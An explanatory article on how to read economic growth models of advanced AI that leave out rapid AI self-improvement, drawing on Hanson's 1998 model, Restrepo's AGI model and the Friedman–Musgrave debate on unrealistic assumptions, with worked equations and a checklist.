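# Economic models that leave out rapid AI self-improvement: how to use them as tests and where they stop applying

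## What these models assume and what they are used for

An economic growth model is a set of equations for how an economy's output changes over time. Economists have applied such models to advanced AI since at least the 1990s, asking what happens to growth and wages if machines can do most human work. Many of these models assume that machines may multiply, get cheaper and take over jobs, but that AI will not keep producing better AI at an ever faster pace. A *no-explosion model* is a model of an economy with advanced AI whose assumptions rule out this rapid, self-sustaining improvement. The name refers to the "intelligence explosion" that the statistician I. J. Good predicted in 1965.

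### Output, inputs and technology

Most growth models descend from the one Robert Solow published in 1956. At its centre, as Landmann explains in *Understanding Economic Growth*, is a production function that links output to capital, labour and technology. A production function is a formula for how much an economy can make from given inputs. Capital means machines, buildings and other equipment, and technology covers everything that lets the same inputs yield more. A common version is

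$$Y = A\,K^{1/3}L^{2/3}$$

where $Y$ is output, $K$ capital, $L$ labour and $A$ the level of technology. The exponents are elasticities. An *elasticity* is the percentage change in one quantity that a one percent change in another brings about, with other inputs fixed. Here one percent more capital gives about a third of a percent more output, and doubling capital with the same workforce raises output by only 26 percent. Doubling $A$ doubles output.

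Because each extra machine adds less than the one before, growth from capital alone eventually stops, and lasting growth in output per person has to come from $A$. Solow's model does not explain $A$. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2018) says that changes in technology "simply arrive exogenously from a 'black box'". A quantity is *exogenous* if the modeller sets it from outside the model and *endogenous* if the model determines it. Paul Romer shared the 2018 economics prize for making technology endogenous. In his theory, firms create new ideas because they expect to profit from them.

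Robin Hanson's 1998 paper *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* models an economy in which growth rises sharply once machines can do human work, even though they never design better machines. Hanson, an economist, wrote output as a product of general technology, labour, computers and all other capital, and counted sufficiently intelligent machines as labour. General technology improves by 1 percent a year and computer prices halve every two years, whatever else happens in the economy. Before machines can do human work, output grows by 4.3 percent a year and doubles in 16 years. Afterwards it grows by 45 percent a year and doubles in 18 months, because the workforce can expand as fast as people are willing to pay for more machines, and because fast-improving computer technology accounts for more of production.

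Hanson then tried an endogenous variant, in which technology improves with accumulated production experience, and chose its parameters to reproduce the same 16-year doubling time. If the exponent on human labour falls from 0.25 to 0.241, with machines taking up the difference, the doubling time drops from 16 years to 14 years in the exogenous version and to 13 months in the endogenous version. At 0.24, the endogenous version has no steady growth path, and growth accelerates continually.

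So a no-explosion model can still produce fast growth. In a review of the field, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023), Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek explain that output grows faster than exponentially if robots can replace workers completely in production and technology improves at a steady exogenous rate. They distinguish machines that replicate themselves from machines that improve themselves, and replication alone is enough for a dramatic acceleration. A model can also make technology endogenous by including research and still have no explosion, if returns diminish too quickly.

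### Good's argument and its missing premise

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine "could design even better machines", and an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, states what Good left implicit, that the design process repeats, with each AI creating a successor that is better at creating AI.

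Good's argument for an intelligence explosion also needs a premise about the size of the gains, because AIs could keep designing better successors without ever becoming much more capable. Suppose the second AI is 10 percent more capable than the first, the third is 5 percent more capable than the second, and every later gain is half the previous one. The improvements would continue forever, but no system would be more than about 21 percent more capable than the first. The philosopher David Chalmers, whom Eliezer Yudkowsky quotes in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), called the premise Good needed the proportionality thesis, the thesis that an increase in the intelligence of the designers yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems they can design.

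Diminishing returns are one reason to doubt that premise. As a field advances, the easy discoveries run out and the same effort produces less progress, though how much less varies greatly. In the estimates that Trammell and Korinek review, technology across the whole economy has improved about a third as fast as research effort has grown. With returns that low, automated research alone could not sustain even exponential growth if the population stayed constant. But semiconductor efficiency has grown about five times as fast as the workforce behind it, assuming the industry gained nothing from progress elsewhere, which could be enough to support explosive growth.

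Yudkowsky argues for expecting strong returns from AI in particular. People made all their gains from agriculture, science and computers without being able to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, whereas an AI could put its gains straight back into its own hardware and algorithms. This is a fair objection to extrapolating from industries whose researchers had fixed abilities, but it gives no estimate of the returns.

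Bottlenecks are the other reason. In *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate, Matt Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu discuss a model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones in which invention requires many tasks, none of which can be skipped. Suppose machines take over half the tasks and finish them instantly. If the people who did them retrain and move to the other half, progress doubles in speed but gets no faster than that, however fast the machines become. Clancy, an economist, thinks this describes the last century rather well, because automation kept advancing while growth stayed near 2 percent a year. Besiroglu replies that bottlenecks would have to be large and lasting to prevent explosive growth, with perhaps a quarter of all tasks beyond AI's reach. Money and effort would also flow to whichever tasks were still slowing progress.

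A shortage of data or of computing power for experiments could limit AI research even if none of the tasks require a human. Neither becomes plentiful just because the AI doing the research is clever.

### Four things that people confuse

Much of the disagreement over AI improving AI arises because people use "recursive self-improvement" to mean several different things. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) mostly avoid the phrase and define four terms instead. The last column of the table below adds what each definition leaves open.

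| Term | Meaning | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback loop | A system's outputs today become inputs to it tomorrow | How strong the loop is |
| R&D automatability | AI can, on its own, make technological improvements at least equal to those of human researchers, at equal cost | Whether anyone uses it that way, and whether progress then speeds up |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | AI is enough to speed up AI progress with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute | How far it goes and how long it lasts |
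| Intelligence explosion | AI capability goes to infinity in finite time | Where the real process departs from the equation |

Most technologies have feedback loops, and AI has had them for a long time. A loop can run indefinitely without runaway growth. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in 1942. A reactor's behavior depends on $k$, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. While $k$ was below 1, pulling a control rod out a little way raised the neutron level, which then settled at a new value. Once $k$ reached 1.0006, the level kept climbing, doubling every two minutes until the team shut the reaction down.

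Self-sustaining acceleration is a stronger condition than Fermi's because it requires the percentage growth rate itself to rise, whereas his reactor grew at a constant percentage rate. Cunningham and colleagues apply the idea to *algorithmic efficiency*, the inverse of the computation ("compute") needed to train an AI to a given level of capability. If a tenth of the compute now does the same job, efficiency has risen tenfold. The condition is met if, with human labour and compute held constant, efficiency grows faster in percentage terms the higher it already is. This happens when a one percent rise in efficiency speeds up further improvement by more than one percent, counting all the ways the rise affects improvement. An AI that can do all of a researcher's work may still not meet this condition, so Good's "unquestionably" was too strong. By Cunningham and colleagues' rough calculation,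 AI had not reached the threshold by September 2026, though the feedback loop appeared to be strengthening.

Reaching infinity in a finite time requires still stronger assumptions. A toy model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, which Ord retells, shows how it could happen in theory. AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. They then run twice as fast themselves, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. These times add up to four years, by which point there have been infinitely many doublings. But if each round of improvement takes at least some minimum time, such as a week to train the next model or make the next chip, only finitely many rounds can happen before any given date. Growth can then still outpace every exponential, but it never becomes infinite.

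Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects capability to become literally infinite. "Intelligence explosion" usually means a very fast rise in capability driven by AI improving AI, so readers have to check whether a writer means this or a literal infinity. Showing that capability cannot become infinite does not defend a no-explosion model, because such a model also rules out self-sustaining acceleration.

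### Why modellers leave self-improvement out

The most practical reason for leaving out self-improvement is that it keeps the models easier to solve. Economists usually look for steady-growth solutions, and strong feedback rules these out, as it did in Hanson's variant. Hanson added in an October 1998 mailing-list post that there was less consensus on how to model endogenous growth, and that complex models are harder to compare and evaluate.

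Modellers also leave out AI self-improvement because there is no record of it comparable to the decades of data on past automation. They like to calibrate their models, choosing the numbers so that the model reproduces the past. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, for example, Jones and Tonetti (2026) divide past growth in key sectors of the US economy among its causes, and find that at the level of individual tasks the productivity of machines has risen at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of workers. Trammell and Korinek note that many analyses concentrate on production and leave research aside, partly because economists understand production better and partly because automation has historically affected low-skilled work more.

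Caution is another reason for leaving out rapid self-improvement. Trammell and Korinek noted in an earlier version of their review that most studies had kept to the immediate, moderate and likely effects of AI, because nobody could be sure that transformative effects would arrive on any particular schedule. Hanson chose exogenous technology for a more tactical reason. His results were already startling, and he wanted something closer to a lower bound on growth so that readers would not suspect the results came from some peculiar feature of the model. That is a sensible way to argue for fast growth, but it does not make the model's other results conservative. In Hanson's main case, wages eventually fall as fast as computer prices, so if AI made computers cheaper still, the exogenous version would understate the fall in wages.

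### Uses and domain of applicability

No-explosion models have three main uses. They can test whether an argument depends on an explosion, because a conclusion that follows in a model without one does not require it. They give predictions, about wages or growth for example, to compare with data. Working through their equations can also reveal effects that nobody had thought to look for.

All of this can hold even if the models are false in some conditions. A model's *domain of applicability* is the range of conditions in which its conclusions are reliable for a stated purpose. Newtonian mechanics, the standard example, wrongly treats an object's mass as constant at any speed. Richard Feynman, in the transcript of Lecture 1 of *The Feynman Lectures on Physics*, gives a version that is true, which is that mass is constant to within one part in a million below a hundred miles a second. At 87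 percent of the speed of light, according to the National Academies Press page *Motion*, mass doubles. (Many physicists now prefer to call mass constant and put the change into momentum; the factor of two is the same.) An engineer can therefore ignore the correction when designing a bridge but not when designing a particle accelerator.

Feynman's version of the law includes a limit on speed and a tolerance for error, and a no-explosion model needs equivalents of both. The equivalent of speed is the strength of AI's effect on its own improvement, and the *boundary* is the point at which that effect becomes so strong that the model no longer applies. The tolerance depends on the purpose, so the same model might be good enough for predicting next year's wages but useless for predicting wages in twenty years.

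An engineer can use relativity to calculate the exact error in Newton's laws at any speed, but economists have no agreed theory of self-improving AI with which to calculate the error in their growth models. Clancy explains that every growth model relies on simplifications that were harmless in the setting it was built for, and that the further economists take a model from that setting, the less certain they can be that all the simplifications are still harmless.

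## Finding the assumption and deciding what kind it is

Economists rarely list "no intelligence explosion" among a growth model's assumptions. The exclusion usually follows from the form of one or two equations, so a reader has to find it there before judging whether it does any harm.

### Tracing what drives AI progress

The first place to look is the equation for how technology changes over time. Models of AI may have several such equations, covering the amount of computing power, the efficiency of algorithms and the share of tasks that machines can do. If the right-hand side of an equation contains only a fixed growth rate or a date, the quantity it describes is exogenous. If it contains research effort, the next question is whether AI supplies any of that effort. If it does, the last question is whether the resulting progress leads to more or better AI, or only to more goods.

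The feedback may be indirect. In the standard equation that Trammell and Korinek use,

$$g_A \propto A^{-\beta} L^{\lambda}$$

$g_A$ is the growth rate of technology $A$, and $L$ is the population that researchers come from. The exponent $\beta$ measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances, and $\lambda$ how much extra researchers add to the pace. AI appears nowhere. Now let machines replace the researchers, while the rest of the economy still needs people. The stock of machines grows with output, which in this model is proportional to $AL$. Putting $AL$ in place of $L$ gives

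$$g_A \propto A^{-\beta}(AL)^{\lambda} = A^{\lambda-\beta}L^{\lambda}$$

Better technology raises output, output pays for machines, and the machines improve technology. If $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$, each advance speeds up the next and growth explodes. If $\lambda$ is smaller, each advance slows the next, so a model can include the whole loop without producing an explosion.

| Where the exclusion sits | How to recognise it | What would remove it |
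|---|---|---|
| Exogenous trend | Technology or compute grows at a given rate, or new abilities arrive on given dates | Making the rate depend on AI's abilities |
| No AI in research | AI produces goods, and people do all the research | Letting AI supply research effort |
| Fixed share of automated tasks | The share never changes | Letting the share rise as AI improves |
| Low returns to research | AI does research, but each advance makes the next much harder | A higher estimate of the returns |
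| Short horizon | The results stop after a few years | Running the model for longer |

The assumption is easy to spot when a model uses an exogenous trend, as Hanson's 1998 model does, or leaves AI out of research, as Daron Acemoglu's work on AI and growth does. Other forms of it take more care to find.

A fixed share of automated tasks creates the kind of bottleneck that Clancy and Besiroglu debated. How tightly it limits output depends on how well more of one task can make up for less of another. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one half, people cut their relative use of a task by half a percent when it becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to another. Trammell and Korinek's formula then implies that unlimited machines, doing a share $b$ of the tasks, multiply what the same workers could produce alone by $1/(1-b)^2$. That is 4 times if machines can do half the tasks,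 100 times for 90 percent, and 10,000 times for 99 percent. The same arithmetic applies if the tasks are research tasks and the output is new technology. If the share rises over time, the cause of the rise also matters. When machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, output can grow exponentially, but the timetable of automation is then another exogenous trend.

Low returns are harder to notice because the model does include AI researchers. The relevant ratio is $\lambda/\beta$, which is about a third for the economy as a whole, as noted earlier. If the population grows by 1 percent a year, technology grows in the long run by 0.33 percent a year with human researchers and 0.5 percent with automated ones, because automation changes the multiplier on population growth from $\lambda/\beta$ to $\lambda/(\beta-\lambda)$. Trammell and Korinek also cite an estimate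 of 3/5, which corrects for the fall in researchers' average ability as research expanded. With that ratio, automation raises the growth of technology from 0.6 to 1.5 percent a year. At a ratio of 1 there is no steady growth rate, so whether the model explodes depends on the estimate of this one ratio.

Some modellers prevent an explosion by capping the speed of research, for example because experiments have to be run in sequence. Others do it through incentives. If inventions arrive faster, each inventor has less time to profit before a rival invents something better, so firms invest less in research. Trammell and Korinek describe a model by Aghion, Jones and Jones in which automating part of the research process lowers growth.

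Over a short horizon, a model can look accurate even if it omits a feedback loop that is already running. Suppose self-improvement adds 1 percent to AI capability in the first year, 2 percent in the second, 4 percent in the third, and so on. Capability will be 3 percent higher than a model without self-improvement predicts after two years, and 77 percent higher after six.

### Three meanings of the same assumption

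Economists have long disagreed about whether it matters that a theory leaves something out. In a 1953 essay, Milton Friedman argued that they should judge a theory by its predictions, not by the realism of its assumptions. For example, a formula for falling bodies that ignores air resistance works well for a ball dropped from a roof but badly for a feather, and we learn this by testing it. Friedman also claimed that "the more significant the theory, the more unrealistic the assumptions", because a significant theory explains a lot with few factors. Caamaño Alegre (2020), in *Controversies on the Empirical Significance of Auxiliary Assumptions*, quotes his example of a completely realistic theory of the wheat market, which would have to include the colour of the traders' eyes.

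By Friedman's test, a no-explosion model is acceptable if it predicts well. The test has little power here because, while AI's effect on its own progress was weak, models with and without that effect would have made nearly the same predictions. Their past success therefore cannot show which will predict better once the effect is strong.

Musgrave (1981), in *'Unreal Assumptions' in Economic Theory*, replied that Friedman had failed to distinguish three kinds of assumption. A negligibility assumption states that some factor has too small an effect to matter. A domain assumption specifies where the theory applies, for example only where the factor is absent. A heuristic assumption simplifies the argument at first and is relaxed later. Caamaño Alegre illustrates the difference with Musgrave's example, "assume that the budget is balanced". An economist who writes this may mean that an unbalanced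 budget would make no detectable difference, that the conclusions hold only if the budget is balanced, or that the unbalanced case will come later.

"Assume that AI does not rapidly improve itself" can have any of these meanings, and the author should give the reader something different in each case.

An economist forecasting next year's wages may leave out self-improvement because they think it exists but is too weak to change the answer. This is a negligibility assumption. It could be false, so the economist should estimate the effect and state how much error is tolerable. In *Unrealistic assumptions and unnecessary confusions*, Mäki reads some of Friedman's unrealistic assumptions as claims of negligibility that predictions can test. For AI, one way to check the claim before the data arrive is to run the model without feedback and again with the strongest plausible feedback, then report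 how far the results differ.

A domain assumption makes the conclusion conditional: if AI does not speed up its own development, wages will behave in a certain way. That can be true even if AI does speed up its own development, but the conclusion then does not apply. The author should state a condition that other people can measure, and anyone who applies the model to a real economy should give evidence that the condition holds there. Nobody can use such a model as evidence against an explosion, since its author assumed there would be none. Musgrave also pointed out that a theory becomes less testable as its domain becomes more unrealistic, because no fact can contradict a theory whose conditions never hold.

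If the assumption is heuristic, the author should go on to relax it, or at least give a reasoned guess about which way that would move the results, and the results are not forecasts until then.

An assumption can change from one kind to another for good reasons. Newton at first treated the planets' pull on one another as negligible. When astronomers' observations became more precise, the assumption became a first approximation, and the later theory of perturbations relaxed it. Musgrave worried that economists make such changes under criticism without noticing. Suppose an economist forecasts 2 percent growth and says that self-improvement is too weak to matter. Critics produce evidence that it is strong. The economist answers that the model applies only to economies without strong self-improvement and, when pressed again, that it was only a first approximation. Either answer might be reasonable,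 but the forecast depended on the original claim, so the economist should have withdrawn both.

Mäki disagrees with Musgrave's view that a false assumption of this sort must be temporary. His example, which Caamaño Alegre retells, is Johann Heinrich von Thünen's model of farming around a single isolated city. Von Thünen assumed uniform soil and climate to isolate the effect of distance on how farmers use land, and the model is informative about distance even if nobody ever adds mountains and rivers. A no-explosion model can similarly separate the effect of machines replacing workers from the effect of machines improving machines. That justifies conclusions about replacement, but not a forecast for a world in which both are happening. Mäki also warns that some omissions defeat a model's purpose. An economist who leaves institutions out of a model of a developing economy may fail to explain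 that economy, much as a biologist would fail to explain the human body without the heart.

*Tractability assumptions and the Musgrave-Maki typology* (Hindriks, 2006) distinguishes the assumption that a factor is absent from the reason for making it. It adds tractability to the possible reasons, meaning that the assumption makes the equations easier to solve. Tractability may explain why a model excludes self-improvement, but it is no reason to believe the results. The reader still has to ask whether self-improvement would change the results only slightly or whether they hold only without it.

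### Numbers estimated in a different world

Evidence that an effect is negligible comes from the past, and the relationships it depends on may not last. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas made this objection to the way governments used statistical models to compare policies.

One of Lucas's examples was the Phillips curve, the tendency in past data for unemployment to be lower when inflation is higher. In his model, sellers who see their own price rise cannot tell at once whether demand for their product has gone up or all prices have, so they produce more whenever prices rise faster than they expected. If inflation has averaged 2 percent, a year of 3 percent brings extra output, and an economist looking at the data sees an apparently stable trade-off. But if the government holds inflation at 3 percent to exploit it, sellers come to expect 3 percent and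 the extra output disappears.

According to the Lucas critique, people's decisions depend on the conditions they face, so a relationship estimated under one policy may change under another. Lucas stressed that accurate short-term forecasts are little evidence that a model can predict the effects of a new policy, because forecasters kept their models accurate by frequently re-estimating them.

Lucas was writing about policy. He mentioned technological change only in a footnote, as a separate reason for a model's parameters to drift, and said a random walk (a series of unpredictable steps) probably described that drift well. Applying his critique to AI therefore extends it, but naturally, since economists estimated the returns to research while people were doing the research. Trammell and Korinek give reasons why the returns could be higher for AI. As research expanded, it drew in people of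 lower average ability, whereas a company can run many copies of its best AI. Large AI systems might also combine more ideas at once than a human brain can. But progress may depend on information from real-world activity, which does not necessarily grow with the number of AI researchers. The Lucas critique thus applies equally to using past data to confidently predict an explosion and using it to confidently rule one out.

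### A worked example: Restrepo's economy with AGI

The economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, studies wages and growth in the long run after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as the knowledge of how to do every kind of human work with compute. The amount $X$ of any kind of work that gets done is

$$X = L + \frac{Q}{\alpha}$$

where $L$ is the human labour on it, $Q$ the compute, and $\alpha$ the amount of compute that replaces one unit of labour. If replacing an hour of an accountant's work takes 50 units of compute, $\alpha$ is 50. If no machine can do the work, $\alpha$ is infinite.

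Restrepo divides work into bottleneck work, such as producing energy, which has to expand or become ever more valuable as the economy grows, and supplementary work, perhaps including hospitality and the arts, which does not. He proves that the economy eventually automates all bottleneck work. In the simplest case, where all work is of that kind, output becomes

$$Y = p\,(Q + H)$$

where $Q$ is now total compute, $H$ is the compute that would replace all human workers, and $p$ is the output from one more unit of compute. Labour and compute now simply add together.

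A worker's wage is then the value of the compute that would do the same job. If each unit of compute yields 40 cents of output, the accountant earns 20 dollars an hour, however much compute the economy adds. People in supplementary work earn less than the value of the compute that could replace them, because otherwise automating their work would be profitable. Labour's share of income is at most $H/(Q+H)$, which falls towards zero as compute grows.

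Restrepo also shows that total wages do not fall below their pre-AGI level. This is because workers could always set up a zone without AGI and reproduce the old economy there, so competition ensures that they earn at least as much outside it. He notes that this argument fails if the zone must compete with the AGI economy for land or some other scarce resource.

Restrepo's model treats progress in both compute and algorithms as exogenous. Compute grows along a path that is "assumed exogenous", and nothing in the equations lets AI design better chips or build factories faster. For each kind of work, $\alpha$ becomes finite by some given date and then settles at a fixed value, so AI does not improve the algorithms, and eventually they stop improving. A footnote distinguishes AGI from superintelligence, which Restrepo describes as AGI that recursively improves itself.

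The second half of the chapter puts AI into research. Output is now multiplied by a level of technology $Z$, which grows according to

$$g_Z = Z^{-\beta}\,G$$

where $G$ is the amount of scientific work, by people or by AI. In the long run technology grows at $g_Q/\beta$ and output at $g_Q(1 + 1/\beta)$, where $g_Q$ is the growth rate of compute. If compute grows by 30 percent a year and $\beta$ is 3, technology grows by 10 percent and output by 40 percent. A reader who checked only whether AI does research might conclude that self-improvement is in the model. But $Z$ raises the output of goods and never affects compute or $\alpha$. The AI scientists do not improve AI.

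Restrepo writes in the introduction that using AGI for science "does not lead to a singularity". After deriving the growth rates, he writes only that there is "not necessarily" an explosion, because that would require an exploding amount of compute. The later version is the accurate one, because he assumed the growth rate of compute and so cannot use the model to show that compute will not explode.

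Changing one line of the model shows how much this matters. Suppose the economy spends a fixed share of its output on new compute, and ignore wear and tear. For large $Q$, output is proportional to $ZQ$, so compute grows at a rate proportional to $Z$. The growing stock of compute keeps raising $Z$, so growth accelerates without end however large $\beta$ is, unless something outside the model, such as an energy shortage, stops it.

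What kind of assumption the exogenous path of compute is depends on the conclusion. For the result that labour's share goes to zero, it is a negligibility assumption, and Restrepo justifies it, because the result only requires compute to become large enough, for whatever reason. For the growth rates, it is a domain assumption, because they hold only if compute grows at a steady exponential rate.

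Dates also depend on the assumption. Restrepo puts a human brain at $10^{15}$ to $10^{18}$ operations per second, so eight billion people amount to roughly $10^{25}$ to $10^{28}$. Trammell and Korinek's figures imply that Nvidia's chips alone supplied about $10^{22}$ in early 2026 and that this capacity was doubling every ten months. Even if AGI as efficient as the brain already existed, capacity would have to double 10 to 20 more times, which would take 8 to 16 years, to match all human brains and so cap labour's share at one half. If AI halved the doubling time, this would take 4 to 8 years.

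The assumption that algorithms stop improving is a domain assumption, and Restrepo states it as a premise. Labour's share would go to zero even without it, but his results for wages depend on it. If algorithms became twice as efficient at every task, replacing the accountant would take 25 units of compute instead of 50, each unit would yield 80 cents instead of 40, and the wage would still be 20 dollars. If they improved unevenly, wages would fall for people whose work had the fastest drop in the compute needed to replicate it, and rise for others.

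Restrepo's chapter also makes a heuristic assumption. He first fixes the share of compute that goes to science, to make the main forces clear, and then relaxes that assumption by working out which share would be best. He does not relax his assumptions about the growth of compute or algorithms in this way.

### Checklist

1. Find every equation for technology, compute, algorithms or automation, and write down what drives each one.
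2. Check whether AI does any research in the model. If it does, check whether that research improves AI or only the production of goods.
3. If the feedback loop is complete, find the number that keeps it from exploding, and find out whether the estimate comes from human researchers.
4. Compare the model's time horizon with the time that feedback would need to build up.
5. For each conclusion separately, decide whether the exclusion is a negligibility, domain or heuristic assumption. Judge by how the author uses the conclusion as well as by what the author calls the assumption.
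6. Look for what the author owes: an estimate of the omitted effect, a measurable condition, or a version with the assumption relaxed.
7. Change the one equation that excludes self-improvement, and see which conclusions survive.
8. Compare the abstract and introduction with the formal results, and restore any condition that went missing on the way.

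## Testing whether an argument needs self-improvement

The usual case for an AI-driven economic boom starts with AI improving itself. As Davidson, Halperin and colleagues describe it in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, AI companies use their models to develop the next ones, this may trigger an intelligence explosion, and the resulting abundance of intelligence boosts technology and production throughout the economy. A no-explosion model can test whether the boom depends on the explosion. It removes AI's effect on its own improvement, leaves everything else in place, and shows whether output still grows rapidly.

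If a conclusion still follows in a model without rapid self-improvement, it does not depend on an intelligence explosion, and someone who thinks explosions are impossible needs a different reason to reject it. The conclusion could still be false, because it depends on the model's other premises, such as that machines can do nearly every job, and the debate is then about those premises.

If rapid growth disappears in a model without AI self-improvement, the argument may depend on self-improvement, but the model may also lack something else. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu estimates AI's effect by multiplying the share of tasks it affects by the average cost saving on those tasks. Using existing estimates of both, he finds that total factor productivity (output relative to all inputs combined) rises by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years. The calculation leaves out self-improvement,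 but the result is also small because the estimates cover a limited set of tasks and modest savings. Adding self-improvement and changing nothing else can show which omission matters. If rapid growth returns, the two sides disagree about self-improvement. If it doesn't, something else is holding growth down.

### Hanson's economy with machine workers

Hanson's model is a good one to work through because the calculation fits on a page. Its production function is

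$$Y = A\,L^{\alpha}K^{\beta}M^{\gamma}, \qquad L = H + U$$

where $A$ is general technology, $M$ is ordinary computers, and $K$ is all other capital, including education. Labour $L$ is the sum of human labour $H$ and the labour $U$ of machines intelligent enough to replace people. Ordinary computers make workers more productive, whereas a unit of $U$ does exactly what a unit of $H$ does.

People either consume output or invest it. Ordinary computers and machine workers have the same price, $P$, which falls over time. At first machine workers cost too much to be worth building, so $U$ is zero. Once they earn as much as ordinary computers, investors start to build them.

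Hanson looks for steady growth with a constant interest rate. Other capital then grows at the same rate as output, $g_Y$. Computers grow faster, at $g_Y + d$, where $d$ is the rate at which their price falls, because the same spending buys more of them every year. Putting these rates into the production function gives

$$g_Y = g_A + \tilde\alpha\, g_H + \beta\, g_Y + \tilde\gamma\,(g_Y + d)$$

and solving for growth gives

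$$g_Y = \frac{g_A + \tilde\alpha\, g_H + \tilde\gamma\, d}{1-\beta-\tilde\gamma}$$

Here $\tilde\alpha$ is the weight on human labour and $\tilde\gamma$ is the weight on computers of both kinds. Without machine workers, these equal $\alpha$ and $\gamma$. When machines can do every job, $\tilde\alpha$ drops to zero and $\tilde\gamma$ rises to $\alpha+\gamma$, because people can then buy labour at a falling price.

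Hanson sets $\alpha$ to 0.25, $\beta$ to 0.50 and $\gamma$ to 0.02. The human population grows by 1.5 percent a year and general technology by 1 percent. Computer prices halve every two years, which makes $d$ about 34.7 percent.

| | No machine workers | A few jobs stay human | Machines can do every job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on human labour, $\tilde\alpha$ | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Weight on computers, $\tilde\gamma$ | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
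| Top of the fraction | 2.1% | 8.7% | 10.4% |
| Bottom of the fraction | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Growth per year | 4.3% | 31% | 45% |
| Time for output to double | 16 years | 27 months | 18 months |

These are continuously compounded rates, so 45 percent amounts to 57 percent over a year. The top of the fraction becomes five times as large because falling computer prices now count for more, and the bottom halves because the economy can make its own workers.

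Growth in the model is therefore rapid even without self-improvement, and even if machines take over gradually. In a later version, machines take over one type of job after another, starting with those where people have the smallest advantage. Suppose that advantage is three times as large for the job three-quarters of the way through this order as for the job one-quarter of the way through. By Hanson's calculation, machines could then go from doing 25 percent of job types to 75 percent in four years, with output per person growing by 22 percent a year.

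Hanson's result does depend on computer prices continuing to fall. If prices stopped falling on the day machine workers arrived, the formula would give $0.01/0.23$, or 4.3 percent, which is no faster than before. A critic could object that human engineers may not be able to keep prices falling at that pace, so AI would have to help. The fall in prices is exogenous in the model, so the model can't be used to test this objection.

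Another model avoids the objection by holding technology fixed. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, assume that doubling the number of workers and the amount of capital doubles output. In Hanson's model, doubling all the inputs raises output by only 71 percent. With full doubling, an economy that can build its own workers can keep growing quickly without inventing anything. They calculate that it grows by more than 30 percent a year if

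$$\bar c \le 150{,}000 \times s^{10/7}$$

where $\bar c$ is the cost in dollars of an AI system that does one person's work and $s$ is the share of output that people save and invest. If AI software were as efficient as the human brain, they estimate that such a system would cost about 15,000 dollars. Saving 20 percent of output would then be enough, and rich countries have often saved that much.

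The condition ignores depreciation. If chips lose a fifth of their value every year and other capital loses a twentieth, the required saving rate rises to about 30 percent. The estimate of how much compute it takes to replace a worker matters more. If the true amount were over ten times the estimate, no saving rate would be high enough, and explosive growth would again depend on better computers or algorithms. So once AI can do human work, explosive growth is possible without further technological progress, but only if running that AI is already cheap.

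### Wages and the owners of capital

The same test applies to the claim that only an intelligence explosion could make human labour nearly worthless. In Hanson's model, wages rise in proportion to output per person until machine workers arrive. After that, nobody will pay a person more than it costs to use a machine for the same work. That cost is $(r+d)P$, because the machine's owner has to earn interest at rate $r$ on its price $P$ and make up for the price falling at rate $d$. Since $r$ and $d$ are constant, wages fall in proportion to $P$, halving every two years.

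In Hanson's model, output booms even without AI self-improvement, but the number of machine workers grows faster, at about 80 percent a year, so output per worker falls. Hanson compares this to Malthus's argument that population growth would eat up any gain in production. Wages could also fall below what a human needs to live on, if machines cost less than that to run.

People who own capital could do very well. Suppose a household earns 50,000 dollars a year from work and 5,000 from capital, and reinvests enough to keep its share of the world's capital constant. After four years of growth at 45 percent, it earns 12,500 from work and about 30,000 from capital. After six, it earns about 6,000 from work and 75,000 from capital. A household with the same wages but no capital earns only the 6,000. Average income per person rises rapidly if humans as a group keep a constant share of capital, but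 nothing in Hanson's model ensures that they do.

A few human-only jobs, such as those where customers might value being served by a real person, are enough to make wages rise in the long run instead of falling. If such jobs keep human labour's weight at 0.05, as in the middle column of the table, wages eventually grow by about 30 percent a year. But if the weight fell at once from 0.25 to 0.05, wages would first drop to a fifth of their previous level and take five or six years to recover. Including these jobs in the model slows economic growth only from 45 to 31 percent, so the forecast of rapid growth is much more robust than the forecast of falling wages.

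### Automating production and automating research

In Hanson's model, machine workers produce goods but never do research. In the September 2025 revision of their review, Trammell and Korinek compare the effects of automating production, research, or both, and conclude that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically.

The simplest case has machines that can replace workers perfectly, so that

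$$Y = AK + BL$$

where $A$ can be read as the number of machines that a machine can build in a year, and $B$ as the output of a worker. If $A$ is 1.5 and the economy reinvests a fifth of its output, the stock of machines grows by 30 percent a year even if $A$ never improves. Output soon grows at almost the same rate. If $A$ does improve, growth keeps accelerating. Labour's share of income falls towards zero in either case.

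Natural resources would slow this down. If land and other resources receive 5 percent of income, and people cannot make more of them, long-run growth is the rate of technological progress divided by that 5 percent. Technology that improves by 1 percent a year then gives 20 percent growth. In an economy with human workers, where capital receives a third of income, the same 1 percent is divided by the remaining two-thirds, which gives 1.5 percent growth. Even with limited land, automating production makes growth about 13 times as fast.

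The effects of automating research are less certain if producing goods still requires people. With a typical estimate of the returns to research, the basic model gives only a small permanent increase in growth, as calculated earlier, though there could still be a large temporary one. If AI software were as efficient as the brain, Nvidia's chips in early 2026 could have run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly as many as there are human researchers in the world. A burst of research on this scale might also produce machines that automate everything else, so research might not stay the only automated part of the economy for long.

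| What AI automates | Growth | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|
| Production only | Much faster, and accelerating unless a scarce resource prevents it | Falls towards zero |
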